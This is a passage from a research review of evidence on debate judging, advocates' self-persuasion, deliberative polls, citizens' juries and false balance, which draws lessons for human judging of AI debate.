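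Judges' politics are harder to balance out. Debate judges often aim to start each round as a clean slate, with no opinion on the motion. In *The "dirty slate"*, Gantt (2005) examined tournament results and surveyed perceptions of bias in parliamentary debate, and found signs of political bias in both. The surveys can only show that people think judges are biased. Tournament results are more direct evidence, but one political side could also win more often because the motions suited it. A stronger test would have judges with different politics judge the same debates, as Barnes did with experts and newcomers.

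### When the audience votes on the motion

In some public debates, listeners give their opinion of the motion itself. The American organisation Open to Debate, formerly Intelligence Squared US, runs Oxford-style contests in which the audience votes for, against or undecided before and after the speeches. The side whose share of the vote rises more wins.

An analysis of 119 of these debates, published by Open to Debate, found an average swing of 10.3 percentage points towards the winner among people who had taken a side. The median swing was 15.3 points on science and technology and 7.6 on politics. According to the analysis, arguments may change more minds on scientific questions because people know less about them and have fewer party loyalties to guide them.

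A swing is a poor measure of who argued better, because an unpopular side has more people to win over. In a post for Econlib, the winner of a debate scored this way points out that a debater whose position has no supporters at the start cannot lose.

*Winning a Debate* analyses 88 Intelligence Squared contests. In six of them, the official winner converted a smaller share of both its opponents and the undecided than the loser did. One was a 2018 debate on whether safe spaces are dangerous. Beforehand, 57% of the audience said yes and 25% said no. The speakers for the motion converted 44% of their opponents, while the speakers against it converted 26%. The speakers for the motion also won more of the undecided. But 44% of the smaller group was 11% of the audience, and 26% of the larger group was about 15%, so the side against the motion gained more votes overall and won.

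The swing also doesn't show how many people changed their minds. In a debate about whether Western democracy was threatening suicide, described in Open to Debate's *Thoughts From The Lectern*, 8% of the audience switched from for to against and another 8% switched the other way. These changes cancelled out, so the result depended on the undecided, whose share fell from 28% to 6%.

None of this shows whether the audience's opinions improved. A Danish study gives some idea of what changes an audience's opinions. From 1975 to 1985, Danish television broadcast 37 debates on questions such as whether to restrict abortion. In each, about a hundred randomly chosen citizens of one town voted near the start and again at the end. Kock, Jørgensen and Rørbech (1998), in *Rhetoric That Shifts Votes*, looked for features that distinguished the debaters who gained more votes. The table leaves out ties and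 debates in which both sides, or neither, had the feature.

| Feature of the debater | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ended the questioning of witnesses on a point of their own | 19 | 2 |
| Had a noticeably intense gaze | 11 | 0 |
| Called a witness with a relevant and weighty first-hand example | 9 | 2 |
| Closed with several independent reasons | 2 | 12 |
| Relied on abstract values | 0 | 8 |

Lincoln-Douglas debaters must build their cases on an abstract value, such as every woman's right to control her own life. Appealing to such values seems to have been a losing strategy with the Danish public. Kock and colleagues suggest this is because these appeals tell listeners nothing new about the issue. Alternatively, listeners who held the value may already have been on that side before the debate.

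Kock and colleagues conclude that fair and thoughtful argument tends to win such debates. The success of first-hand examples gives this some support, but winning was also associated with an intense gaze, which has no bearing on whether the abortion law should change. The researchers knew who had won when they classified the debaters, and they tested many features, so some of these patterns may reflect hindsight or chance.

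### Debaters who persuade themselves

Debates can also change the beliefs of the people taking part. Self-persuasion is the drift of advocates' beliefs towards the side they were assigned. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) looked for this effect among 473 debaters from 58 countries, who argued 19 motions at four international tournaments. The debaters learned the motion and their side 15 minutes before each debate. Because sides were assigned at random, a consistent difference in beliefs between the sides must have come from the assignment.

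Before each debate, debaters answered questions about facts, attitudes and confidence. They answered the questions about facts and attitudes again afterwards, but only those at the two online tournaments answered the confidence question again. The examples in the table come from the motion on whether to regret the European Union's introduction of free movement.

| Measure | Question | Gap between sides before the debate | Gap after |
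|---|---|---|---|
| Factual beliefs | How likely is it that a statement useful to one side is true, such as a survey result about British attitudes to the Schengen Area? | 7.2 points | 5.1 points |
| Confidence | How likely is it that teams supporting the motion will come first in at least half of the other rooms? | 5.9 points | 7.9 points |
| Attitudes | How should the researchers divide money between a neutral charity and one that campaigns for free movement? | 0.1 of a step on a nine-step scale | 0.2 of a step |

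The confidence question left out the debater's own room, so it measured how strong debaters thought their side's case was rather than how they rated their own skill. At the online tournaments, the confidence gap was already 6.9 points before the debate, so it grew less than the table suggests. The researchers rewarded accurate answers to the questions about facts and confidence.

Before the debate, the gaps in factual beliefs and confidence were each about a quarter of a standard deviation. The gap in donations was too small to distinguish from zero until after the debate. Averaged over all three measures, the effect was about a fifth of the average in laboratory studies. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that laboratory researchers may choose especially divisive issues, and that journals may prefer to publish large effects.

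Donations come closest to measuring the debaters' values, and they moved least. This might mean that an assigned side affects people's values less than it affects their view of the evidence. But at the online tournaments, the donation question came last, when debaters were short of time. At the two in-person tournaments, the donation gap before the debate was larger and statistically significant.

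An hour of argument did not bring the sides together. The gap in factual beliefs narrowed slightly and the other two gaps widened slightly, but all three changes could have been due to chance, and the study might have missed a modest narrowing. At the online tournaments, the average number of opposing arguments debaters could think of rose from 2.8 to 3.5, so they had not simply ignored their opponents.

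Political differences in factual beliefs narrowed over the debates. Left-leaning and right-leaning debaters differed by 4.6 points beforehand in how far their factual beliefs favoured a motion that suited their politics, and by 1.4 points afterwards. Many debaters had been assigned to argue against their own politics, so the debates did not reinforce the political division as they reinforced the division between assigned sides.

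The researchers could use the factual questions to check whether self-persuasion made beliefs less accurate. Judges at the online tournaments, who had no side to defend, gave more accurate answers than the debaters. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 did not clearly reduce the bias. More experienced debaters showed about half as much bias on the facts, but their confidence shifted just as much as other debaters' did. Debaters whose beliefs fit their assigned side also received higher scores, so believing one's own case may help one win.

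### Lawyers who must advise as well as argue

A debater's private opinion doesn't decide the round, but lawyers have to both argue their clients' cases and give those clients honest advice about them. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, tested how well 391 American law students could separate these two tasks. The students worked in groups of three on a real insider-trading case and were randomly assigned to argue for the government, argue for the defendant or act as a Supreme Court justice. Most had at most 30 minutes to read about the case and then argued it for 10 minutes.

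The students then predicted which side would win in the Supreme Court. Half of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with 40% of the student justices and only 20% of those who had argued for the defendant. The students had the same materials, so the gap shows that their roles had influenced some of their predictions, whichever side should have won.

In two of the six classes, Spamann reminded half of the students that they were no longer advocates and should answer as neutral observers. The reminder had no detectable effect, though the sample was too small to rule out a useful effect. A more demanding exercise may work better. In an earlier experiment that Spamann cites, asking participants to list the weaknesses of their own case eliminated the bias, but they were not lawyers and the dispute was not about a point of law.

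People can become biased without preparing an argument. In an experiment in *The automatic influence of advocacy on lawyers and novices* (Melnikoff and Strohminger, 2020), participants read a story that made clear whether an executive accused of embezzlement was guilty. They then became his prosecutor or defence lawyer in a game that consisted of pressing a key to remove the word "innocent" or "guilty" from a screen, with $10 bonuses for the best players.

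This was one of ten experiments with 3,104 people in total. Merely giving people an incentive to advocate changed their beliefs about character, guilt and punishment. The bias also appeared among professional lawyers and people paid to be accurate. How much someone deserves to be punished is a normative judgment, so these results suggest that an advocate's role can affect people's values as well as their view of the facts.

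*The Adversarial Bias* (Simon, 2025), a review of this research, concludes that an adversarial role skews how legal actors interpret evidence and what they believe, and also affects their motivations and emotions. Prosecutors make some important decisions themselves, without a neutral judge or jury that might limit the harm. In *Zeal Spillovers* (Simon and Melnikoff, 2024), laypeople played prosecutors in a simulation, and the bias affected their decisions about whether to seek an indictment and their judgments before a plea negotiation.

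Legal experience seems to protect against some other influences. *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases* found that gruesome descriptions of harm affected the decisions of 45 criminal judges and 60 criminal attorneys less than those of 64 other people. The study did not test the effect of being assigned a side, so lawyers may be good at discounting vivid language and still come to believe their own case.

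### What debating teaches

People often defend competitive debate as an education in reasoning, and there is good evidence that it helps students. Schueler and Larned, in *Interscholastic Policy Debate Promotes Critical Thinking and College-going*, followed 3,515 members of the Boston Debate League between 2007 and 2018. They measured how each student's results changed with participation, to control for lasting differences between students. Debate raised English test scores by 0.13 standard deviations, about 68% of what an average student learns in ninth grade.

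Most of the gain was in analytical reading, and students who had been doing worst before they joined benefited most. There was also evidence that debaters were more likely to finish high school and go on to college. But the students had chosen to join, so the results might not apply to those who would have to be persuaded. The American Educational Research Association reports that Schueler and Larned left it to future research to establish whether debate helps students distinguish fact from opinion or see other people's perspectives. Both skills matter more for normative judgment than a reading score does.

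Even a large improvement in students' reasoning would not show that debates produce better verdicts. A student who spends a weekend arguing for and against compulsory voting may become much better at analysing arguments, even if every judge picks the wrong winner. The student can also use that skill to defend whichever side they are assigned next, including the worse one. Better debaters might expose more of each other's mistakes, or they might make a bad answer harder to recognise.

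Verdicts also depend on the judges, and experience seems to do little to make judges agree. The experts at the HWS Round Robin included former finalists and chief judges from the world championships. Before discussing a debate, they agreed with one another only slightly more than people did who had learned the rules half an hour before the tournament.

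## Deliberative polls

Unlike tournament judges, the people in a deliberative poll discuss the issue themselves, usually over a weekend, and researchers compare their opinions before and after. The political scientist James Fishkin devised the method in 1988 because ordinary polls often record opinions that people have barely thought about. One voter among millions has little reason to study an issue. A deliberative poll is meant to show what the public would think if it had the time and information to consider the issue properly.

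A poll usually works like this:

1. Researchers draw a random sample of the public and survey its members.
2. They invite these people to a weekend event and give them materials with arguments for and against each proposal.
3. They randomly assign participants to small groups. Trained moderators make sure that each side gets a hearing, and keep their own views to themselves.
4. Each group agrees on questions to put to a panel of opposing experts or politicians in a session with all the participants. Group discussions and panels alternate through the weekend.
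5. Participants privately answer the original survey again. They never vote or try to reach a group decision.
6. Where possible, a control group that doesn't attend answers both surveys. If its opinions change too, something other than the event, such as the news, may be responsible.

According to the Center for Deliberative Democracy's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, Fishkin has directed or advised every poll, and fees from the trademark support the centre's research. He also co-wrote the main studies of the results, so much of the evidence comes from people with a stake in the method.

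### Crime and punishment in Manchester

The first poll brought 301 people from across Britain to Manchester in April 1994 to discuss crime. *Considered Opinions* (Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell, 2002) reports that average opinion changed on 35 of 52 questions by more than chance would explain. Support for sending more offenders to prison fell from 3.68 to 3.19 on a five-point scale, and participants became more protective of suspects' rights. Average support for the death penalty hardly moved, but 42% of participants gave a different answer when asked again, and their changes cancelled out.

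The participants also learned a lot about the subject. The share who knew that Britain had the largest prison population in Western Europe rose from 50% to 80%. The share who knew that it had more people serving life sentences than the rest of the European Community combined rose from 20% to 58%. Their general knowledge of British politics did not improve over the weekend.

Luskin and colleagues then tested whether learning explained the changes in opinion. They grouped the policy questions into five topics, and on four of them, people who answered more factual questions correctly at the end had moved further in the direction of the overall change. Someone who got all seven right moved about 7 to 10% of the scale further than someone who got none right. The average starting opinion of a participant's small group made less difference, which suggests that people weren't simply conforming.

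This is only a correlation, though. The people who knew most at the end may have been the most careful listeners, and careful listeners might change their minds for reasons unrelated to prison statistics. This poll also had no control group, although Luskin and colleagues knew of no news that could have caused such changes.

### America in One Room

A later poll had a control group and covered some of the most divisive issues in American politics. In September 2019, 523 registered voters completed a weekend of discussion in Dallas, in groups of about 13. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) compared them with 844 people from the same national survey panel who stayed at home. Both groups rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

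Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarized. On each of these, at least 15% of Republicans had chosen one end of the scale and at least 15% of Democrats had chosen the other. In each party, most of those who took a position were also on the same side as their party's extreme. The table shows average ratings for six of the 26 proposals.

| Proposal | Republicans before and after | Democrats before and after |
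|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.30 → 2.39 |
| Keep protecting immigrants who arrived illegally as children | 4.64 → 6.11 | 8.74 → 9.25 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 4.24 → 6.15 | 7.16 → 8.56 |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | 3.26 → 2.57 | 8.31 → 6.34 |
| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | 2.68 → 1.35 | 6.82 → 3.51 |
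| Adopt a Green New Deal | 3.50 → 2.96 | 8.10 → 7.94 |

Compared with the control group, the two parties moved significantly closer together, or ended up on the same side, on 20 of the 26 proposals. The Green New Deal was one of the exceptions.

The parties rarely met in the middle, even when the gap between them shrank. On immigration, Republicans moved a long way towards the Democrats, who became slightly more certain of their own position. Democrats became less enthusiastic about expensive economic programmes after hearing concerns about the national debt. Both parties came to like the bond for newborns less, and the gap narrowed because Democrats, who had liked it more at first, lost more of their enthusiasm.

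People who began at 0 or 10 became more moderate on all 26 proposals. Some of this would happen anyway, because someone at the end of a scale can only stay there or move inwards. But they moved inwards significantly more than the control group did, so the limits of the scale can't explain all of the change.

The participants also felt warmer towards the other party. On a scale from 0 to 100, Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. The control group's ratings hardly changed.

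### What lasted

These changes of opinion mostly faded. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) surveyed the participants and the control group again ten months later. The participants' views on the polarized proposals had moved back considerably towards where they started, and the remaining effect disappeared when the researchers compared them with the control group.

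This is a poor result if opinions should be stable as well as informed. Fishkin and colleagues reply that a deliberative poll is supposed to record what people think while the arguments are fresh. The participants had since gone back to their usual friends and news sources during a bitter election campaign.

The reversal doesn't show which opinions were better. People may return to their old view because they forgot a good argument or because they saw through a bad one. Researchers could try to tell these apart by reminding participants of the main arguments on both sides before a later survey. If opinions then returned to what they were at the end of the weekend, forgetting would be the more likely explanation.

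Shortly before the 2020 election, the control group planned to vote for Joe Biden over Donald Trump by a margin of 3.8 percentage points, and the participants by 28.2. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this difference to a "civic awakening", in which participants followed the campaign more closely, learned more about politics and had more confidence in their own opinions. However, their analysis doesn't account for most of the gap. They found no significant effect on vote choice through these three factors, and they estimate that changes in policy views over the weekend made participants only about two percentage points more likely to intend to vote for Biden.

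In *The Long-Term Effects of Deliberation Among First-Time Voters*, Siu studies the same question with two follow-up surveys of more than 400 young people who deliberated in July 2024.

### Agreeing about what is in dispute

Deliberation could help a group decide even if its members still disagree. Suppose three voters rank three options:

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
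| Ann | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Carl | C | A | B |

Ann and Carl prefer A to B, Ann and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Carl prefer C to A. Each voter's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences are circular, like the judge's preferences between the town's spending packages. If the group votes on two options at a time, whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the winner. For example, C wins if the first vote is between A and B, and A wins if the first vote is between B and C.

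This can't happen if the voters' preferences are single-peaked, meaning that all the options lie along one line and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. Suppose the options are a low, medium or high tax. People who want a low tax should prefer medium to high, and people who want a high tax should prefer medium to low. The two groups agree about how the options are arranged, even though they disagree about which is best. If an odd number of voters stand in order of their favourite tax, the favourite of the person in the middle will beat every alternative.

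With three options, a ranking fits a line as long as it doesn't put the middle option last. Ann ranks C last, Ben ranks A last and Carl ranks B last, so whichever option goes in the middle, the line fits only two of them. Any group that ranks three options without ties has a line that fits at least two-thirds of its members, because at least one option is ranked last by no more than a third of them and can go in the middle.

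In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) examined 13 issues from nine polls. For each issue, they measured the largest share of participants whose rankings of the options fitted a single ordering of those options along a line. After deliberation, this share was 10 percentage points higher on average. It rose by 14 points on issues that had received little public attention, such as how Texas should meet its electricity needs. On three prominent issues, including whether Australia should become a republic, it did not rise on average. People may already have heard enough about those issues to see them in similar terms.

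Participants' first choices became more alike on only four of the 13 issues, so they had not simply come to agree. On eight issues, deliberation changed which option would beat each of the others in a majority vote. Learning seems to have contributed, because the share rose by 15 points among people who knew more at the end and by 5 points among those who knew less.

List and colleagues use a choice between coal, natural gas and wind power to illustrate how discussion could produce this result. Participants learn that coal is cheap but dirty, wind is clean but expensive, and gas is in between. They can then place the three on a line from cheapest to cleanest, even if they disagree about how much clean air is worth.

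However, a shared line can leave out something important. Suppose a resident cares most about local jobs and ranks coal first, wind second and gas last, because a gas plant would employ the fewest people. That ranking doesn't fit the line from cheapest to cleanest. If the discussion persuades the resident to think only about cost and pollution, the group's preferences will become more coherent, but the group may lose a good reason. A narrow criterion in Lincoln-Douglas debate can exclude good reasons in the same way.

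Deliberation may not always prevent circular majorities either. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, Rafiee Rad and Roy ran computer simulations in which deliberation tended to make the group's preferences less coherent when participants were strongly biased towards their own opinions.

### Why some groups grow more extreme

Many mock juries showed group polarization when they rated punishments. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues looked for this and two related problems in 21 deliberative polls. They counted each small group's opinions on each issue as one case, for a total of 2,601 cases.

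| Possible problem | What would count as a sign of it | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity | Opinions within the group became more alike | 60% |
| Polarization | The group's average moved towards the nearer end of the scale | 45% |
| Domination | The group's average moved towards the starting opinion of its men, or of its richer or better-educated members | 45–49% |

The average shifts were also very small, even though individual answers moved by about a fifth of the scale on average. Luskin, Sood and colleagues conclude that participants mostly responded to the merits of the arguments. But opinions that changed at random would also move towards the nearer extreme about half the time, so the result is better evidence against strong group pressure than for good reasoning.

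An average across many issues can also hide a consistent shift on one of them. In Manchester, all 20 groups moved further towards the side they had started on when the topic was the social causes of crime, and none did when the topic was the police. When every group moves the same way, the cause is probably something they shared, such as a good argument that everyone heard or a slant in the briefing materials or expert panels. Tests for polarization can detect a tendency for groups to talk themselves into extreme views, but they don't show whether a shift came from a good argument or from slanted information.

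Discussion had a very different effect in a Colorado study. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and the psychologist Reid Hastie gathered 63 people into groups of about six. The groups in Boulder were mostly liberal, and those in Colorado Springs mostly conservative. Each group discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples, without moderators or balanced materials, and tried to agree on an answer. Afterwards, members' private opinions had become more liberal in Boulder and more conservative in Colorado Springs, and opinions within the groups had become more alike.

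Several design differences could explain the contrast. A liberal group in Boulder would have heard few conservative arguments, because hardly any of its members held conservative views and no briefing or expert presented the conservative case. In a deliberative poll, random assignment usually puts people with different views in the same group, and the briefing materials and expert panels supply arguments that the group might miss.

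The Colorado groups were also trying to agree, unlike participants in a deliberative poll. People trying to agree have to reveal their positions and have a reason to go along with an emerging majority. Luskin, Sood and colleagues suggest that asking for a group decision encourages conformity and may also make polarization and domination more likely. Deliberative polls avoid this by discouraging shows of hands and collecting opinions privately.

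The two formats differ in so many features that comparing them can't show which matter most. Researchers could instead gather like-minded people and add one feature at a time. If balanced arguments alone stopped the group from growing more extreme, a like-minded panel judging an AI debate might be fairly safe, because the opposing system would supply the arguments the panel lacked. If the pressure to agree mattered more, the judges should record their verdicts privately and not try to reach a common one.

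### Measuring reasoning instead of opinion change

Studies of deliberative polls have mostly tracked how many people changed their minds and in which direction. *A different take on the deliberative poll* points out that these studies have rarely examined other aspects of opinion quality, such as whether a person's views on related issues are consistent with each other.

*How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Deliberative Reason Index, which is meant to measure how well people's reasons and preferences fit together across a group. Participants rate a set of statements about an issue and rank the policy options. For every pair of participants, the researchers then compare how much the two agree about the statements with how much they agree about the policies. A group scores well if these levels of agreement are similar.

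Suppose two people both think that clean air matters far more than cheap electricity, but one prefers wind power and the other prefers coal. This pair lowers the score, because at least one of them may not have connected their reasons to the options. If they disagreed about clean air as well, the pair would raise the score. The index therefore doesn't reward agreement for its own sake, and a group's score can rise without anyone changing their preferred policy.

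Niemeyer and colleagues applied the index to 19 deliberative forums. Scores rose in the great majority, and rose most where the organisers had first helped participants work as a group and develop norms for discussion.

People can score high and still judge badly. If a slanted briefing persuaded everyone that wind turbines cause cancer, and they all then ranked wind power last, their reasons and preferences would fit together very well. A low score can also be misleading, because the person who prefers coal might live in a mining town and have a good reason that wasn't among the statements.

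### Whether informed opinions are better ones

Fishkin and his colleagues have good evidence that people learn and change their opinions during deliberative polls. Luskin, Sood and colleagues define improvement as movement towards the opinion a person would hold with unlimited information and reflection, which is much like reflective equilibrium. They accept that nobody can observe that opinion.

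Learning true facts doesn't always bring people closer to the opinion they would hold if they were fully informed. Someone in Manchester might learn that Britain has the largest prison population in Western Europe and decide that it should lock up fewer people, then learn that Britain also has unusually high crime and return to their original view. The first fact made them better informed but moved them away from what they would think if they knew both. In the Manchester study, Luskin and colleagues say that still more information could push opinion in another direction, and claim only that participants came to look more like ideal citizens than they had before.

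Some of the changes in Manchester were not mainly about facts. Participants had to choose between the risk of convicting innocent people and the risk of letting guilty people go free. After the weekend, more of them preferred to risk letting the guilty go free. Experts who defended suspects' rights had asked participants to imagine being wrongly accused.

That exercise may have corrected a blind spot, because people who have never been arrested may rarely think about what it would be like. But another expert could have asked them to imagine being attacked by someone whom a court had wrongly acquitted. Researchers could have everyone do both exercises, with half starting as the accused and half as the victim. If the order affected their final answers, the change would be weak evidence of better judgment. If it didn't, and people still became more protective of suspects, it would be harder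 to dismiss the change as a product of the experts' framing.

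## Balanced briefings and competing experts

People's opinions in a deliberative poll depend partly on what they read and whom they hear, so whoever writes the briefing and chooses the experts could bias the result. Organisers try to prevent this by involving people with opposing views in both tasks. AI debate has no editor to keep the arguments balanced and relies on two opponents to correct each other. Deliberative polls use both balanced briefings and competing experts, so their record offers some evidence on how well each method works.

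### How organisers prepare a forum

According to Participedia, a database of public-participation projects, policy experts from both parties and an advisory committee prepared and vetted the briefing booklet for America in One Room, the weekend of discussion in Dallas.

Meta and Stanford ran a similar forum in November 2025, asking 319 Americans to consider rules for AI glasses, which can record and interpret what the wearer sees. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports that an advisory committee vetted the briefing, which came in written and video versions. Participants could also question a chatbot that drew only on the briefing, and 56.5% did. The forum otherwise followed the usual format of a deliberative poll, but online.

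The committee that vetted the briefing also supplied many of the experts. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) describes the same arrangement at an earlier Meta forum, which covered 38 proposals about how AI should deal with its users. A committee that overlooks an objection when vetting the briefing may also fail to supply an expert who would raise it.

Moderators are not supposed to fill gaps in the discussion with their own views. The *Online Deliberative Polling Facilitator's Guide* suggests that if nobody argues against a proposal, the moderator should ask what its opponents would say. If a participant says something untrue, the moderator must never call it false, but can ask what the others think, what the briefing says, or whether the group wants to put the question to the experts.

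### A proposal in a real briefing

UH Hobby School's *Greater Houston Deliberates* is a booklet from a deliberative poll on immigration in Houston, Texas. Each proposal is a single sentence above two columns of numbered arguments, which a group of advisers from across the political spectrum had discussed. The first proposal would let police ask crime victims about their immigration status if the officers reasonably suspect that the victims are in the country unlawfully. In shortened form, the arguments are:

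| For | Against |
|---|---|
| Some victims are undocumented, and police should be free to enforce immigration law. | Victims may not report crimes if they fear questions about themselves or their families. |
| If officers can't tell who committed the crime, they should be able to ask everyone involved. | Crime may become easier in areas where victims are afraid to come forward. |
| Local police should cooperate with immigration officers as they do with other federal agents. | Few local officers can recognise the documents that prove immigration status. |
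| Consistent enforcement will reduce crime involving undocumented immigrants. | A victim could suffer twice, first from the crime and then from the threat of deportation. |

The columns mix predictions with moral claims. Researchers could study whether victims would stop reporting crimes, but no study could settle how much it matters that a victim of violence might face deportation. The booklet also gives conflicting predictions about crime, with no evidence for either.

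Vetting did not remove every inconsistency from the briefing. One argument against making all private employers check workers' eligibility electronically refers to "a time of record unemployment". On the next page, an argument for more work visas refers to "record low unemployment figures". The first phrase may be a slip, but both arguments support a more lenient policy, so an opponent in a live debate would have had good reason to point out the contradiction.

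### Reading, listening and talking

A person who judges an AI debate alone would miss the group discussion that people have at a forum. How much this matters depends on whether discussion or information changes opinions more.

*Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, 2010) tested this in a deliberative poll in and around New Haven, Connecticut. Participants considered whether to expand the local airport and whether towns should share tax revenue. A random half discussed revenue sharing first, and the rest discussed the airport first. After the first session, everyone had received the same invitation and briefing materials, but only half had formally discussed revenue sharing, so a difference between the halves on that issue would come from the session.

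The sessions produced most of the change in opinion on revenue sharing, according to *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, a summary of the experiment by the research centre J-PAL. They had less effect on opinions about the airport, probably because people had already heard a lot about it. J-PAL lists only 133 participants from an interview sample of 1,032.

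*When Does Deliberation Begin?* (Goodin and Niemeyer, 2003) followed an Australian citizens' jury as it considered an environmental issue. A citizens' jury is a small group that hears witnesses and then deliberates. Jurors' attitudes changed more while they were taking in information than during the formal discussion. Goodin and Niemeyer think jurors were already deliberating in their own heads.

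The two findings may be compatible, because the researchers divided the process in different places. The formal sessions of a deliberative poll normally include questioning experts, while a citizens' jury usually hears its witnesses during the information phase. Listening to experts could therefore explain much of the change in both studies. The Australian jurors also received information first, so their discussion could only change the opinions they already held by then. Researchers could separate the two effects by having some juries discuss the issue before they hear any witnesses.

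Goodin and Niemeyer's evidence comes from a single jury, but if they are right, someone who judges an AI debate alone may still do much of the thinking that a forum encourages.

### One page for every voter

Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review gave people the results of a deliberation they had not attended. The state lets citizens propose laws and put them to a public vote. According to the foundation Democracy Fund, 24 randomly selected voters spent five days on each review, studying one proposal and hearing testimony from both sides. They then wrote a short statement of the arguments for and against it, which the state printed in the pamphlet it mailed to every household.

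People who read the statement were in much the same position as a judge who reads the transcript of an AI debate, because they had not met the witnesses and could not question them.

One of the first reviews, in 2010, concerned Measure 73, which increased minimum sentences for some repeat offenders. In an account published by LSE, the researchers report that reading the statement changed what voters in an online experiment knew, how they weighed values against each other, and how they intended to vote. A telephone survey found a similar link between using the statement and voting choices, though some of its results were mixed. The survey is weaker evidence because people who choose to read a voters' pamphlet probably differ from those who don't.

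How severely to punish repeat offenders is partly a question of value, so the experiment shows that even a short text can change value judgments, though not necessarily for the better.

The evidence on knowledge is stronger. *Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge* (Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues, 2023) combined experiments on 13 reviews held between 2010 and 2018. The experiments tested 10,872 registered voters on a total of 82 factual claims, and reading the panel's statement improved voters' knowledge. Readers showed little sign of accepting or rejecting claims according to which side the claims helped.

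Knowledge rose more among people with greater faith in deliberation. They may have trusted the statement because fellow citizens had questioned both sides and had no obvious reason to mislead them. An AI debater is trying to win, so its judge has less reason to trust its claims. A citizen panel could instead watch the debate and write a page for everyone else, but this would add several days and another group of people who could judge wrongly.

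Many Oregon voters also did not know about the statements. Democracy Fund reports that nearly half of the state's voters knew about them in autumn 2012, but the true share may have been lower. A presentation on *The Citizens’ Initiative Review* puts the response rate of that year's telephone survey at 4%, and people who agree to answer questions about politics are probably more interested in politics than most voters.

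### Who sets the question

A briefing can be perfectly balanced and still answer the wrong question. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, held with Microsoft, PayPal and others, asked how people should use AI agents and where users saw the most value in them. Someone who thought companies should not release such agents at all would have had to challenge the question itself.

Sponsors don't always get the answers they might want. In the forum on AI glasses, opposition to glasses that automatically determine when to record rose from 55% to 73%. But in all ten national samples from Meta's forums between 2023 and 2025, the share of participants who thought AI had a positive effect on their lives rose by 1 to 12 percentage points. Participants may have learned about real benefits or adopted the sponsor's perspective on the subject, and the figures alone don't show which.

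Organisers can reduce their influence by taking the question from an outside source. The Oregon panels considered measures that were already going to a vote. In October 2025, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* took its proposals from a Colorado law on AI systems that make decisions about people. Whoever writes the question for an AI debate has the same influence as an organiser.

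### Who gets to testify

Roberts, Lightbody and colleagues (2020), in *Experts and evidence in deliberation*, studied three citizens' juries on wind farms in Scotland, with 47 members in total. An oversight board chose possible witnesses, and the organisers approached 25 people to recruit seven. None of the seven were women. One was a member of the oversight board, who became a witness because the organisers could find nobody else. The witnesses were unpaid, which may favour people whose employer or cause benefits from their taking part.

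Letting jurors choose the witnesses is one answer to the objection that organisers pick them. In South Australia, a large jury on nuclear power selected its witnesses from a list of 200 people, 40 of whom the jurors had suggested. However, people new to a subject may not know whom they need to hear, and may choose witnesses who agree with them.

Organisers also defend their own choices. Asked how participants could know the experts were neutral, Stanford replied that the experts and advisory groups were balanced, and that participants rated both the experts and the briefings very highly. These ratings are weak evidence of balance, because participants can't mark a briefing down for omitting an argument they have never heard. It would help if outsiders could check how organisers identify and select experts, but *Inclusion and diversity among expert witnesses in deliberative mini-publics* (Roberts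 et al., 2022) found no detailed and transparent account of the process.

Witnesses in the Scottish study also worried that charisma would sway the jurors. Roberts and colleagues report that differences in delivery did affect how truthful the evidence seemed. But the jurors' questions and discussions were mostly about facts and points they had not understood, which suggests that they focused on the content at least some of the time. To measure how delivery affects jurors' conclusions, researchers could have actors give different juries the same testimony, with more or less charm. In a written AI debate, judges can't hear or see the debaters, but the systems can still write charmingly.

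### Equal time for unequal sides

If 97 scientists agree and three don't, a panel with one scientist from each side gives a misleading picture of the field. Critics of journalism call this false balance. A study described by Northwestern University (2022) found that it can make audiences doubt the scientific consensus on subjects such as climate change.

Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether people can correct for false balance when they know the true numbers. In one experiment, 393 people each read a claim about economics and saw what percentage of an expert panel agreed with it. Two of the claims had broad support. For example, 93% of the economists agreed that a carbon tax would be a cheaper way to cut emissions than policies such as fuel-economy rules for cars, and 2% disagreed. The panel was divided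 on the other two. For example, 38% agreed that a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, and 36% disagreed.

Some participants saw only the percentages, while others also read a short comment from one economist on each side. On the claims with broad support, the comments made participants think the experts agreed less and that there was less basis for government policy. The comments made little difference to perceived agreement on the divisive claims.

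Koehler found a similar effect when people estimated films' overall review scores. Everyone saw how many reviews were positive, mixed or negative, but those who also read excerpts from the best and worst reviews were less able to tell acclaimed films from mediocre ones. The effect was modest in two versions of the experiment, at about 0.3 standard deviations, but nearly 0.6 in a third, where participants had to pay attention to each excerpt to rate it. Debate judges also have to pay close attention to both sides, which may make them more vulnerable to false balance.

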